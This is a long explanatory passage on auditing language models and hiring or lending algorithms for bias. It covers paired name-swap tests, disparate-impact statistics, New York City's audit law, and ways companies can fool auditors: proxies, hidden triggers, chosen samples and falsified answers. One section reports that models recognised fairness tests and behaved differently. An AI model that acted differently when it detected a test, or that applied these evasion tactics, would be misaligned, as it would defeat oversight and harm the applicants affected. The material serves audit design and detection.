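and the 22,628 pairs with matching answers contribute nothing to it, since they raise both groups' rates equally.

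To judge whether luck could explain the gap, the auditor also needs only the pairs that disagree. If race made no difference, each of those 1,396 pairs would be as likely to favour one candidate as the other, like a coin toss. The expected split is 698 each way, with a standard deviation of about 19, and 953 is more than 13 standard deviations above that. McNemar's test turns this comparison into a single number. With $b$ pairs favouring one group and $c$ favouring the other,

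$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(510-1)^2}{1{,}396} \approx 186$$

Luck alone produces a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time. The four pairs for each advertisement are not fully independent, so Gao and colleagues also resampled whole advertisements repeatedly, which gave a 95% interval of 1.82 to 2.43 points.

They describe this gap as larger than the one among human employers, which they put at 1.6 points. Kline and colleagues' published headline figure is 2.1 points, which would make the two gaps almost equal. However, the base rates are very different. Human employers contacted about a quarter of applicants, whereas GPT-3.5-turbo returned a yes for 91%.

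The newer models in the study show no such preference for white names:

| Model | White-named only | Black-named only | Gap (positive favours white names) | McNemar statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 953 | 443 | +2.12 | 186 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 | 143 |
| GLM-5.1 | 511 | 895 | −1.60 | 104 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 193 | 354 | −0.67 | 47 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 871 | 904 | −0.14 | 0.6 |
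| GPT-oss-120b | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 | 0.5 |

Of the 13 models released in 2024 or later, seven clearly favoured Black names, and two more favoured them by margins that were not statistically significant after correcting for testing 14 models. The remaining four had no detectable gap. The results for sex were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 other models tested favoured women, by up to 5.80 points (Claude 3 Haiku).

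Gao and colleagues suggest that the later stages of training, in which developers adjust a model's behaviour, first pushed models away from the patterns in their original training text and then towards neutrality. This is plausible, but a paired test can't confirm it, because it compares only finished models. GPT-3.5-turbo is the only model from 2023 in the study, so the claim of a reversal between generations depends heavily on it.

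GPT-oss-120b changed its answer in 2,803 pairs, twice as many as GPT-3.5-turbo, but the changes went in both directions almost equally. It may react to individual names in ways unrelated to race, or its answers may be unstable. To distinguish between these explanations, an auditor can submit the same application twice. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, call the rate at which the two answers differ the noise floor. They cite measurements on six models in which between 2.5% and 23.7% of clinical decisions changed when the same input was repeated, so an auditor who counted every changed answer as discrimination would report it in all six.

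The number of pairs required depends on both the gap and the share of pairs that disagree. For an 80% chance of detecting a gap $\delta$ at the 5% level, when a share $\psi$ of pairs disagree, the auditor needs roughly

$$n \approx \frac{7.84\,\psi}{\delta^2}$$

For GPT-3.5-turbo, this comes to about 1,000 pairs. For Grok-4.1-fast, which had a gap of 0.40 points, it comes to about 35,000, so even 24,024 pairs were too few for a conclusive result.

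### A second audit that found almost nothing

A study of charitable aid found that models favoured minority claimants when rating appeals one at a time but penalised some of these claimants when ranking appeals side by side. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) examined whether the same reversal occurs in decisions that regulators care about. They tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage.

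They took 12 applications in each of three fields and put 40 names on each one. Over 40,726 requests, the models rated applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, and ranked applications in groups of four. They planned 36 comparisons, covering Black, Hispanic, Asian and female applicants in each field and format. About two of these would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance, so they applied a stricter standard to the whole set, and none passed. Hiring ratings were still slightly higher for Black applicants, by 0.047 points on the five-point scale, which is the same direction as in most of Gao and colleagues' newer models.

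Vohra and Ravikiran used planted controls to check that their test could have found a bias. They added disparities of known size to the triage rankings and tested whether their analysis recovered them. The sizes below are in standard deviations.

| Planted disparity | Recovered | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
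| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The analysis reliably recovered the two larger planted disparities but could not distinguish the two smaller ones from zero. The largest measured demographic effect in the rankings was 0.049, about the size of the smallest planted disparity. The researchers collected extra rankings for hiring, which let them rule out a penalty for Black applicants of more than 0.052 places in a ranking of four. They could not rule out penalties that small in lending or triage.

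The order of the applications had at least as much influence as race or sex. Being first on the list gave an application an advantage of 0.094 standard deviations, nearly twice the largest demographic effect, although the difference was within the margin of error. If an auditor always put the group A application first, the result could look like discrimination against group B.

They nearly made a similar mistake themselves. In a side test of different instructions, their schedule happened to put Black names on weaker applications, which produced an apparent penalty of 0.32 standard deviations. The penalty shrank to 0.01 when they compared applications of the same quality. A dishonest lender that supplied the test applications could use the same error in reverse, giving group B's names to the stronger applications so that a real penalty disappeared from the averages.

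### Why the two audits disagree

The results conflict less than they appear to. Gao and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-397B, which both studies tested, favoured Black names by 1.04 points. In the other study, each model decided on 120 hiring applications with Black names and 120 with white names, so a gap of that size would amount to about one decision. That study also used only 12 underlying applications, so it may have included few borderline cases in which a name could change the decision. Gao and colleagues used thousands of combinations of candidate and job, which probably included many more borderline cases.

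So a measured gap of about one point describes the model's behavior on those particular cases, names and form of question, and another reasonable audit may well find nothing. Young and Matthews had a similar experience when they tested 24 configurations of 17 models on pain treatment. None of the 1,386 comparisons between patients was statistically significant after correction, but the share of responses that gave the same reference patient the higher opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93%, depending on the model and its settings. An auditor who tests one configuration may therefore learn little about the one a hospital uses.

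None of this helps a builder hide a large bias. Suppose the lender's model inferred the applicant's group from the name and refused everyone in group B. In every pair of otherwise acceptable applicants, it would refuse only the one in group B. Six pairs would be enough to detect the bias, because if chance decided which applicant in each pair was refused, all six refusals would fall on the same group only one time in 32.

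A small deliberate bias is harder to identify. Suppose a builder lowers group B's approval rate by one percentage point at a lender with 100,000 applicants a year, a fifth of them from group B. As a result, 200 fewer people get a loan each year. But models that nobody is known to have biased deliberately already have gaps of that size, and two competent auditors might disagree about whether the gap exists.

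### A builder who expects the test

A proxy is the easiest way to evade a paired test. In the version of the lending example where all the deleted loans came from one district, the model has no data on group membership, and its inputs include postcodes but not names. An auditor who swaps names will get identical decisions in every pair, so $b$ and $c$ are both zero, and the lender can truthfully report that names don't affect the model's decisions. But if the auditor instead changes the same applicant's postcode from another district to the one whose loans were deleted, the decision will change from acceptance to refusal every time.

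Classic audits were not designed to detect this. *Testing discrimination in practice* describes them as tests of blindness, which check whether a decision-maker directly uses the protected trait. Bertrand and Mullainathan kept the neighbourhood the same within each matched pair, so a preference for certain neighbourhoods would not have affected the callback gap. The chapter concludes that the design probably understates how much morally irrelevant characteristics affect callbacks.

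Swapping postcodes proves that the district affects the decision, but it doesn't directly test the effect of group membership. The lender will reply that a quarter of the district's loans defaulted, and the doctored file supports that. To connect the refusals to group B, the auditor also needs to know what share of each group lives in the district.

Some commercial testing already covers location. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), staff of the recruitment company ManpowerGroup and an academic co-author use language models to write test résumés, varying place of residence as well as sex, age, language and signs of disability. Their trial covered only five jobs and 100 base candidates. One measure gave a borderline warning even for the neutral résumés, which shows why any test should also be run on cases where there is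 nothing to find.

A builder can also build a proxy from several facts. Suppose the model refuses an applicant when at least two of three signals (postcode, school and previous employer) point to group B. If the auditor starts with a typical group A application and changes only one signal at a time, the decision stays the same. Changing all three at once leads to a refusal, and the auditor can then restore them one by one to see which combinations cause it.

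*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) used bundles of this kind. Each of 2,484 realistic résumés had a male and a female version for each of six racial or ethnic groups. The male and female versions differed in names, titles, pronouns and descriptive words, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. Five models estimated a salary for every version, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for the male versions, by 0.98% to 2.82%.

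Changing several details at once makes a bias easier to find but harder to explain. When Keita and colleagues used the same descriptive words in both versions, the name, title and pronouns still raised men's estimates in three of four models in the recruiter role, but in only one of four in the expert role. Where they could detect this effect, it accounted for between a third and three fifths of the gap. The rest came from the descriptive words, which an employer might defend as information about the candidate.

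### Triggers and tests that look like tests

Paired testing will miss a bias that depends on a trigger if none of the pairs contain that trigger. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, found a natural example in six small models. They wrote two versions of each job advertisement with the same job title, one in inclusive language and the other with phrases such as "seamless cultural fit". The second version sharply lowered the models' scores for non-white candidates. An auditor who used only the inclusive versions would have missed this.

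Nobody planted that effect, but a builder could plant a similar one tied to a phrase that only certain customers use. By the $3/p$ rule, random sampling would take a long time to find a rare phrase. It helps to take the surrounding material from the system's real work. The lender, for example, could alter copies of genuine applications from all its products and branches instead of writing a few dozen tidy ones.

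The test itself can also be the signal that makes a model behave well. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four identical applications under names associated with different races and had them choose the purpose of the request from a list, the models picked "a test of fairness or demographic bias" every time. They also ranked all four applications equally every time, but they did so just as consistently when the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. The instructions allowed ties, and a tie is the sensible answer for identical candidates, so a test of this kind can't show whether a model has a hidden preference.

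To disguise the test, the researchers mixed applications of different quality and balanced the names across many groups of four. When asked to describe the purpose in their own words, the models mentioned fairness or bias for 89% of the obvious tests and only 2% of the disguised ones. When given multiple-choice answers, they chose fairness or bias for 70% of the disguised tests, but also for 74% of groups with no racial contrast, so offering the answer evidently made the models more likely to choose it. The models never mentioned fairness in their own words when shown single applications, the format that Gao and colleagues used.

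That protects the auditor from the model but not from the company that runs it, which can search its records for pairs of nearly identical applications. Kline and colleagues spaced out their pairs for a similar reason. The names are also a weakness, because Gao and colleagues took theirs from lists published in earlier audits, and a builder can read the same lists and make sure the model treats those names fairly. Keita and colleagues used at least 670 full names for each group, which would be harder for a builder to exempt. Using many names also keeps the unusual associations of a single name from being mistaken for an effect of race.

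A paired test can give a different result when it includes realistic context. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Karvonen and Marks in which simple instructions against bias stopped working once the researchers added such context. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 points, in favour of Black and female candidates. That is four times the largest racial gap in Gao and colleagues' study, which used a short, bare instruction.

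A model can also pass a paired test because it is poor at judging candidates. Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, tested eight AI platforms on résumés and found that several that looked relatively unbiased could not tell relevant experience from irrelevant experience. If a model gives everyone roughly the same score, swapping names will not change its decisions. Yashwant and colleagues include unqualified candidates in their tests, which would expose such a model, as well as one that promotes weak candidates from a favoured group.

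When an auditor plants a control by adding a disparity to a model's recorded answers, as Vohra and Ravikiran appear to have done, recovering the disparity shows that the calculations work. It doesn't show that the model inferred race from the names, which Vohra and Ravikiran did not measure, or that the questions would have triggered a hidden bias. A more demanding control would be to train a second model with a known bias, preferably one that depends on a trigger, and ask it the same questions without telling the testers. If they miss the bias, they have little reason to trust a finding of no bias in the lender's model. This control costs more, and the auditor still has to guess what kind of bias the builder might have chosen.

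### Cause without motive

A reliable gap in a paired test is strong evidence that the changed detail caused the difference, but it doesn't show which part of the tested system responded to that detail. A company's replies to job applications may reflect its software, its managers or both. Kline and colleagues found that gaps varied little between the outside firms that run companies' hiring websites, and concluded that screening software probably didn't explain the differences between employers. To attribute a gap to a model, an auditor has to query the model itself, and even then can't tell from the result whether training data, later adjustments or standing instructions produced the gap.

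Intent is even harder to establish with paired tests. Kline and colleagues say they measure unequal treatment "however motivated". They note that under a 1977 US Supreme Court decision, a court can sometimes infer a discriminatory motive from differences in treatment. But they consider it unclear whether an audit's statistics alone would win such a case, and expect them to be more useful for directing an investigation towards other evidence.

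That inference is riskier with language models, because gaps of a point or two appear in both directions with no evidence that anyone intended them. The size of a gap can still help narrow down the cause. None of the 14 models in Gao and colleagues' study had a racial gap of more than about three points. If swapping one detail changed a lender's approval rate by 40 points, ordinary training would be a poor explanation, although a faulty transfer that lost 1,200 loans could still explain it.

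## Disparate impact statistics, and who supplies the numbers

A paired test on names did not detect bias in the lender whose deleted loans all came from one district, because names had no effect on its decisions. Counting approvals by group does reveal the problem, and the auditor doesn't have to guess which proxy the builder used, or whether there is one. Three quarters of group B's borrowers live in that district, compared with about 6% of group A's. If new applicants live in the same places, a lender that refuses the whole district and accepts everyone else will approve about 94% of group A and 25% of group B.

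### The ratio and the test

The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants who get the loan, job or interview. The selection-rate ratio, or impact ratio, is the lower of two groups' rates divided by the higher, and is about 0.27 in the district example. Under the four-fifths rule, US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 in employment decisions as evidence of disparate impact. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) notes that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission calls the rule "merely a rule of thumb", and a low ratio does not settle a legal claim.

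The ratio takes no account of how many people applied, so auditors also use the two-proportion test. It measures the gap between two approval rates $p_A$ and $p_B$ against the gap that luck would typically produce:

$$z = \frac{p_A - p_B}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{n_A}+\frac{1}{n_B}\right)}}$$

Here $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of applicants and $p$ is the approval rate for both groups together. If the lender treated the groups alike, $z$ would fall outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 only 5% of the time.

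Suppose each group has 1,000 applicants, and the lender approves 60% of group A and 42% of group B. The ratio is 0.42/0.60 = 0.70, which is below four fifths. The overall approval rate is 51%, and if both groups shared that rate, chance would typically produce a gap of about 2.2 percentage points. The actual gap is 18 points, so $z$ is about 8.

| Applicants per group | Approval rates | Ratio | $z$ |
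|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% and 40% | 0.67 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 60% and 42% | 0.70 | 8.1 |
| 100,000 | 60% and 59% | 0.98 | 4.6 |

An auditor needs to know both the ratio of the two groups' approval rates, which the four-fifths rule tests, and how likely a gap that large would be by chance. With ten applicants per group, the lender breaks the rule, but the difference is two people and could easily be luck. With 100,000 per group, the lender passes comfortably, but group B gets a thousand fewer loans than group A, and luck is a very poor explanation for the difference.

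The ratio can also hide a large difference in refusals when a lender approves nearly everyone. If it approves 98% of group A and 80% of group B, the ratio is 0.82, although it refuses group B ten times as often. A builder who knows the threshold can also aim to just meet it. At the lender with 100,000 applicants a year, a fifth of them from group B, lowering that group's approval rate from 60% to 48% would refuse 2,400 more people and leave the ratio at exactly 0.80. The two-proportion test would easily detect this, so a builder has good reason to prefer an audit that reports only ratios.

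### What an average conceals

Now suppose the lender approved 60% of each group before someone biased the model against 50 members of group B, say women over 60 from one town. The model refuses all 50, 30 of whom it would otherwise have approved. Group B's approvals fall from 600 to 570, so its approval rate drops only from 60% to 57%. The ratio of group B's rate to the other group's is 0.95 and $z$ is about 1.4, so the lender passes both tests.

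An auditor who looks at those 50 people separately finds the ban at once, because if each had a 60% chance of approval, the probability of 50 refusals would be $0.4^{50}$, or about one in $10^{20}$. With these figures, the builder could ban about 70 people before $z$ reached 1.96, and 200 people, a fifth of the group, before the ratio fell below 0.8.

Kearns, Neel, Roth and Wu (2018) studied this problem in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*. In their simplest example, a population divides evenly by race and by sex, and a model accepts only Black men and white women. It accepts half of all men, half of all women and half of each race, but not a single Black woman or white man. Their remedy is to fix a large family of subgroups in advance, such as everyone whom some combination of protected traits describes, and to check them all. If a subgroup makes up a share $\alpha$ of the population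 and its approval rate differs from the overall rate by $\beta$, they require

$$\alpha\beta \le \gamma$$

for every subgroup in the family, where $\gamma$ is a tolerance that the auditor chooses. Multiplying by $\alpha$ means that small subgroups count for less, since nobody can estimate the approval rate of three people. It also gives a builder some room. The 50 banned people are 2.5% of the 2,000 applicants, and their approval rate is 58.5 points below the overall one, so $\alpha\beta$ is about 0.015. An auditor who set $\gamma$ at 0.02 would pass a total ban.

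The number of subgroups makes a full search difficult. With 20 yes-or-no facts about each person, a subgroup can require a yes, require a no or ignore each fact, which gives $3^{20}$, or about 3.5 billion, combinations. A cleverer method may not avoid this difficulty, because Kearns and colleagues proved that auditing subgroups is computationally equivalent to weak agnostic learning, the problem of finding a rule that does slightly better than guessing on data that no simple rule fits perfectly. That problem is hard in the worst case even for very simple kinds of rule.

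If a rule using only protected traits predicts the lender's refusals better than guessing does, the people it picks out are a badly treated subgroup. An auditor can therefore train an ordinary model to predict the lender's decisions from protected traits and check which people it predicts will be refused. Such searches often work well, as Bias Scan did on doctored records, but they aren't guaranteed to find a badly treated subgroup when one exists. A builder who knew which program the auditor uses could look for a subgroup that it tends to miss.

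Chance is also a problem, but only for small bans. The probability of 50 refusals by chance is one in $10^{20}$, which is still negligible when multiplied by 3.5 billion subgroups, so an auditor who found the 50 refusals in a full search could be confident that they were not due to chance. For a ban on 20 people, the probability of 20 refusals by chance is about one in 90 million, so a search of 3.5 billion subgroups could well find such a pattern where there was no ban. A complaint from one of the 20 would help far more than a faster computer, because the auditor could then test a single subgroup.

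### Which differences to explain away

A company with a poor ratio will usually reply, sometimes correctly, that the groups differ in some relevant way. The University of California, Berkeley admitted about 44% of the men who applied for graduate study in 1973 and 35% of the women. When Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell (1975) looked at departments separately in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions*, they found a small gap in women's favour instead. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants.

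The same could be true of the lender that approves 60% of group A and 42% of group B. Suppose it approves 70% of applications for small loans and 30% of those for large ones, regardless of group. If 75% of group A ask for small loans but only 30% of group B do, the overall approval rates are 60% and 42%. The ratio of 0.70 and the $z$ of 8 are correct, even though both groups have the same approval rate within each loan size.

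However, the same adjustment would also clear the lender that doctored the file. Its model refuses everyone in one district and accepts everyone elsewhere, so the gap disappears when the auditor compares applicants within each district. The auditor has adjusted for district, which is the proxy the builder planted. Adjusting for the model's own risk score is worse, because the score determines the decision and adjusting for it would hide almost any bias.

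Companies tend to argue for adjusting for everything that predicts the outcome. The objection is that some predictors are themselves results of discrimination, as when an employer used to keep women out of the jobs that now count as experience. Statistics can't settle that dispute, because it concerns which differences a lender or employer may fairly act on. Bickel and colleagues cleared Berkeley's admissions committees of discrimination but thought earlier schooling and socialisation had steered women towards the crowded fields.

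An auditor looking for engineered bias can apply a narrower rule and accept a factor only if it predicts the outcome in records the builder did not prepare. Loan size might well pass, but the doctored district would fail because its true default rate is 10%, the same as everywhere else. The auditor would still miss a builder who chose a genuine predictor because it tracks group membership. Publishing the gap before and after each adjustment at least lets readers see which factor removed it.

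### New York's mandatory audits

New York City has required statistics of this kind since 2023. Local Law 144 bars employers from using certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has examined the tool within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing the law on July 5, 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes the law as the first in the world to mandate published bias audits of commercial algorithms. The paper calls these audits disparate impact studies because they measure only disparate impact, and only for race and sex.

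The audit has to report impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, so it would expose the model that accepts only Black men and white women. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking it.

For tools that give candidates a score, the audit counts how many people in each group score above the median. That may have little to do with who gets an interview. Suppose groups A and B have equal numbers of applicants, and half of each group scores above the median, so the ratio between the groups' rates is 1.0. If the employer interviews only the top 100 candidates, and 80 of them are from group A and 20 from group B, the ratio for interviews is 0.25. A builder could produce this result on purpose by biasing only the highest scores.

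Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. The search took hundreds of hours, partly because the city keeps no public collection and some organisations had replaced old reports with new ones at the same web address. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, posted by 31 organisations. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. None of the low ratios came from comparisons by sex alone.

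Wright and colleagues' earlier study seems more reassuring, since 96% of the 386 ratios in its 13 reports were above 0.8. The findings are compatible because those reports contained about 30 ratios each, and if 4% of ratios fall short, a report with that many will quite often include at least one that does. For the same reason, one low ratio among 30 is weak evidence against a tool, particularly if it concerns a small group.

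Missing information is a more serious weakness. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and several audits had far more unknown applicants than known ones. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues supposed that all $x$ unknown applicants belonged to a single group. If $s$ of that group's $n$ known applicants were selected, the group's true selection rate must then lie between

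$$\frac{s}{n+x} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{s+x}{n+x}$$

The lender that approved 570 of 1,000 applicants from group B and 600 of 1,000 from group A has a ratio of 0.95. If another 300 applicants did not state their group, and all belonged to group B, that group's approval rate could be anything from 44% to 67%, and the ratio could be as low as 0.73. On this assumption, 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is extreme. When they divided the unknown applicants among the groups in proportion to the known ones, the figure fell to 28%. An employer that wanted an inconclusive audit could make the question about race easy to skip.

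The law also lets auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In a pool of 10,000 applicants, they could leave out a group of 199. Auditors often omitted the ratios for Native Hawaiians, other Pacific Islanders and Native Americans for this reason. An audit might therefore show no disparity even if the tool rejected every applicant from these groups.

Some audits may provide no information about the tool's real decisions. The law allows test data when an employer has too few real records, and 16% of the reports used it. One audit used candidate scores from a random number generator, and another used test data that produced the same selection rate for every group. Auditors may also pool records from many employers that use the same tool, so an employer can post an audit containing few or none of its own decisions. Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington,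 all on tools from the vendor HireVue, appeared to share some underlying results, which pooling could explain. Pooling would also dilute a bias that only one employer had introduced, for example by retraining the tool on its own past hires.

Few companies seem to publish audits. Gerchick and colleagues found them for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, although an industry report says that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. The rest may not be breaking the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule human judgement. In practice, employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell an employer that is ignoring the law from one that the law does not cover, a situation that Wright and colleagues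 named "null compliance".

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of the first two years of enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law and judged it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city department that enforces the law had found one problem in 32 published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The staff also called the city's hotline with test complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department.

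The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews with employers and demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (November 2026) told the law firm's clients to expect more aggressive and sophisticated enforcement by the department in general, with more money and staff. Better enforcement should bring more audits and fewer blank cells, but the records will still come from employers and the companies that sell them the tools.

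### Samples that the company chose

A company can make a biased system look fair by choosing which sample to give an auditor, even if it draws every sample at random. Suppose an auditor asks the lender that approves 60% of group A and 42% of group B for a random sample of 100 decisions from each group. About one such sample in six will have a ratio of 0.8 or more by chance, so the lender can draw samples until one passes and discard the others. With 1,000 decisions from each group, fewer than one sample in 700 would pass.

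*Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (Lafargue, Laurindo Monteiro et al., 2025) tests whether an overseer can catch a company that selects its sample more systematically. In the paper's set-up, the company gives an auditor part of its data, and a supervisory authority can later demand the full dataset. The authority measures how far the company's sample is from the full dataset, then does the same for many random samples of the same size. The company's sample fails if it is further from the full dataset than 95% of the random ones. The paper runs this test with several measures of distance, some covering only group membership and the model's decision and others including everything known about each person. A standard test that compares the distribution of decisions brings the total to seven tests.

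They then played the dishonest company, using seven datasets and eight ways of doctoring a sample. Some kept real people but picked them with altered probabilities, and others changed people's recorded details. One of the most successful replaced records one at a time with other real records, each time choosing the swap that raised the ratio most for the smallest change in the data. This table has the highest ratio that any method reached without failing any of the seven tests:

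| Data, by what the model predicts | True ratio | Sample of 10% | Sample of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income (Adult dataset) | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Employment | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Public health coverage | 0.32 | 0.35 | no gain |
| Bank account fraud | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Moving house | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Income (newer census data) | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Travel time to work | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

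In four of the seven cases, the company could not get near 0.8 without failing a test. In two of the other three, the true ratio was already close to the threshold, so a small change was enough. The third case, the fraud data, is worrying because a 10% sample could show perfect equality even though the true ratio was 0.35. Only about 1% of cases in that file have the outcome in question, so altering a few records was enough. Rare outcomes are common in real audits too, for example when an employer hires one applicant in a hundred.

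Except for the Adult data, each full file had 20,000 people, so even the 10% samples contained 2,000. In every case, doubling the sample reduced what the company could hide. Lafargue and colleagues recommend using large samples, combining tests and, where possible, not letting the company choose the sample. Their figures are close to a worst case, because the researchers assume that the company knows all seven tests and can try 100 samples from each doctored version of the data.

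An authority that holds the full file can compute the true ratio without these tests. The tests can still show that the lender misled the auditor, which is a different accusation, but they assume that the full file is genuine. If the lender deletes records of refused applicants before the authority asks for the file, a sample drawn from the doctored file will match it, and the tests will miss the deletion.

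### Answers that the company prepared

An auditor can avoid the company's records by sending test cases to the model, but the company may recognise the audit and give false answers, much as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests. It doesn't take many. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* calculates that with 200 questions about each of two groups, a company can hide a gap of one percentage point by changing two answers. In general it has to change at least

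$$(d - \varepsilon)\, n_{\min}$$

answers, where $d$ is the true gap in approval rates, $\varepsilon$ is the largest gap the auditor will tolerate, and $n_{\min}$ is the number of questions about the smaller group. An auditor who asks 1,900 questions about group A and 100 about group B therefore makes cheating easy.

One possible defence is for the auditor to know some of the right answers. Replies that look fair but are wrong too often are suspect. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* works out when this defence succeeds. The auditor has a set of cases with known outcomes and accepts the model's replies only if approval rates are equal across groups and the replies disagree with the known outcomes in no more than a set share of cases. That share has to be large enough for an honest but imperfect model to pass.

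An auditor can't detect faked replies by comparing them with a public reference dataset. A company that knows the cases, the outcomes and the tolerance can search for a set of replies that is fair and matches the outcomes within the tolerance, then send that. Such a set must exist, because otherwise the auditor would already know that every acceptable model is unfair and wouldn't need an audit. The same proof applies to any public model or published standard that the auditor might compare the replies with.

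Keeping the dataset secret helps, but how much depends on the task. The researchers tested this on Minnesota census records, where a model predicts whether people have jobs, and on photographs of celebrities, where it predicts attributes such as smiling. To simulate a cheating company, they used four standard methods for making a model fairer, but applied them only to the replies that the auditor would see. Without effective checks, the company could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points. The researchers then set the tolerance at the error rate of the most accurate model they had trained, and increased the number of secret cases from 100 to 5,000. The gap that the company could hide shrank to zero for smiling, which is easy to predict, but not in the other experiments. On tasks where models often make mistakes, a company can pass off false answers as ordinary errors.

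Prior knowledge works worst against engineered bias, where the company created the disparity itself, and best against a company hiding a disparity that already exists in the world. The paper proves that if the auditor's known outcomes show no gap between the groups, the check has no chance of catching a company that makes the smallest changes needed to look fair. The lender with the deleted loans is in this position because both groups actually repay 90% of their loans. When it pretends to approve them equally, its false answers fit the known outcomes better than its real decisions would.

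### Comparing the answers with what customers got

The lender's false answers are reasonable lending decisions, but they aren't the ones its customers received. To catch the lie, the auditor needs a source that the company doesn't control, such as the public website or decisions that customers have shared. In *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues prove that an auditor who uses only the audit interface cannot detect a manipulation that makes the replies look fair. They cite comparisons from the 2024 European Parliament elections, in which researchers found that data from TikTok's official interface differed from what users saw.

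If the auditor can pair each customer's decision exactly with an answer from the audit interface, a single disagreement proves that the interface gives different answers from the system customers use. Usually the pairing is imperfect. An audit interface for a hiring tool might have a field for sex, while the public application form takes only a résumé, so the auditor has to guess the applicant's sex from the first name. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tried a crude rule that guesses sex from the last letter of a French first name, and it was right 94.2% of the time.

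Wrong guesses create mismatches even when the company is honest, so the auditor has to work out how many to expect. In 127 comparisons, errors of 5.8% would produce about seven mismatches, and more than 12 less than 5% of the time. An auditor who finds 13 or more can therefore accuse the company with reasonable confidence. If the company falsifies a share $\gamma$ of its answers and the guesses are right with probability $p$, the expected rate of mismatches rises to

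$$\gamma p + (1-\gamma)(1-p)$$

The method was tested on a model that predicts whether people earn more than $50,000, with a disparate impact ratio of 0.24 between women and men. In its answers to the auditor, the simulated company changed some of the women's negative results to positive ones. Once it had changed about 32% of them, the answers from the audit interface, taken alone, appeared to comply with the four-fifths rule. With 127 comparisons out of a total budget of 750 queries, the auditor had a 70% chance of detecting the falsification. The formula predicts about 43 mismatches at that rate of falsification, which would make detection almost certain. The difference may be because the company altered only women's negative results, so most of the 127 answers were genuine. About 340 comparisons raised the chance of detection to 100% but left fewer queries for measuring the bias itself.

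The auditor must also find out independently how accurate the guesses are. If the company can persuade the auditor that guessing sex from names is right only 65% of the time, it can pass off dozens of mismatches as bad guesses. The auditor must avoid being recognised on the public website too, because the company could then tell the same lies there. The researchers suggest changing internet addresses and imitating ordinary users.

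### Hiding the questions

If a company doesn't know which answers an auditor will read, it is much harder for it to choose which ones to falsify. The paper on oblivious audits cites a 2025 Reuters report that Meta monitored the search terms Japanese regulators used to investigate scams in its advertisement library. According to the report, Meta then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the advertisements that the regulators would have found.

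In the proposed solution, the company and the auditor agree on a list of more cases than the auditor needs. The company records its model's answer to every case and commits to the answers cryptographically, so that it cannot change them later. The auditor then reads a random selection through private information retrieval, a technique for looking up entries in a database without revealing which ones. The company therefore has to falsify answers across the whole list to be confident of looking fair on the selection. The retrieval adds little overhead, since a lookup takes about four seconds even in an eight-gigabyte database.

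To catch falsified answers, the auditor still needs some cases where the model's true answer is known from elsewhere, for example from the company's public service. The researchers calculated the chance of catching a company that hides half of its gap when the auditor has 50 such cases and reads half of the list:

| Data and groups compared | Falsified answers, questions known | Chance of detection | Falsified answers, questions hidden | Chance of detection |
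|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending (COMPAS), race | 39 | 68% | 156 | 90% |
| Credit card default, sex | 38 | 20% | 152 | 36% |
| Hate speech, language | 7 | 1.5% | 26 | 2.8% |

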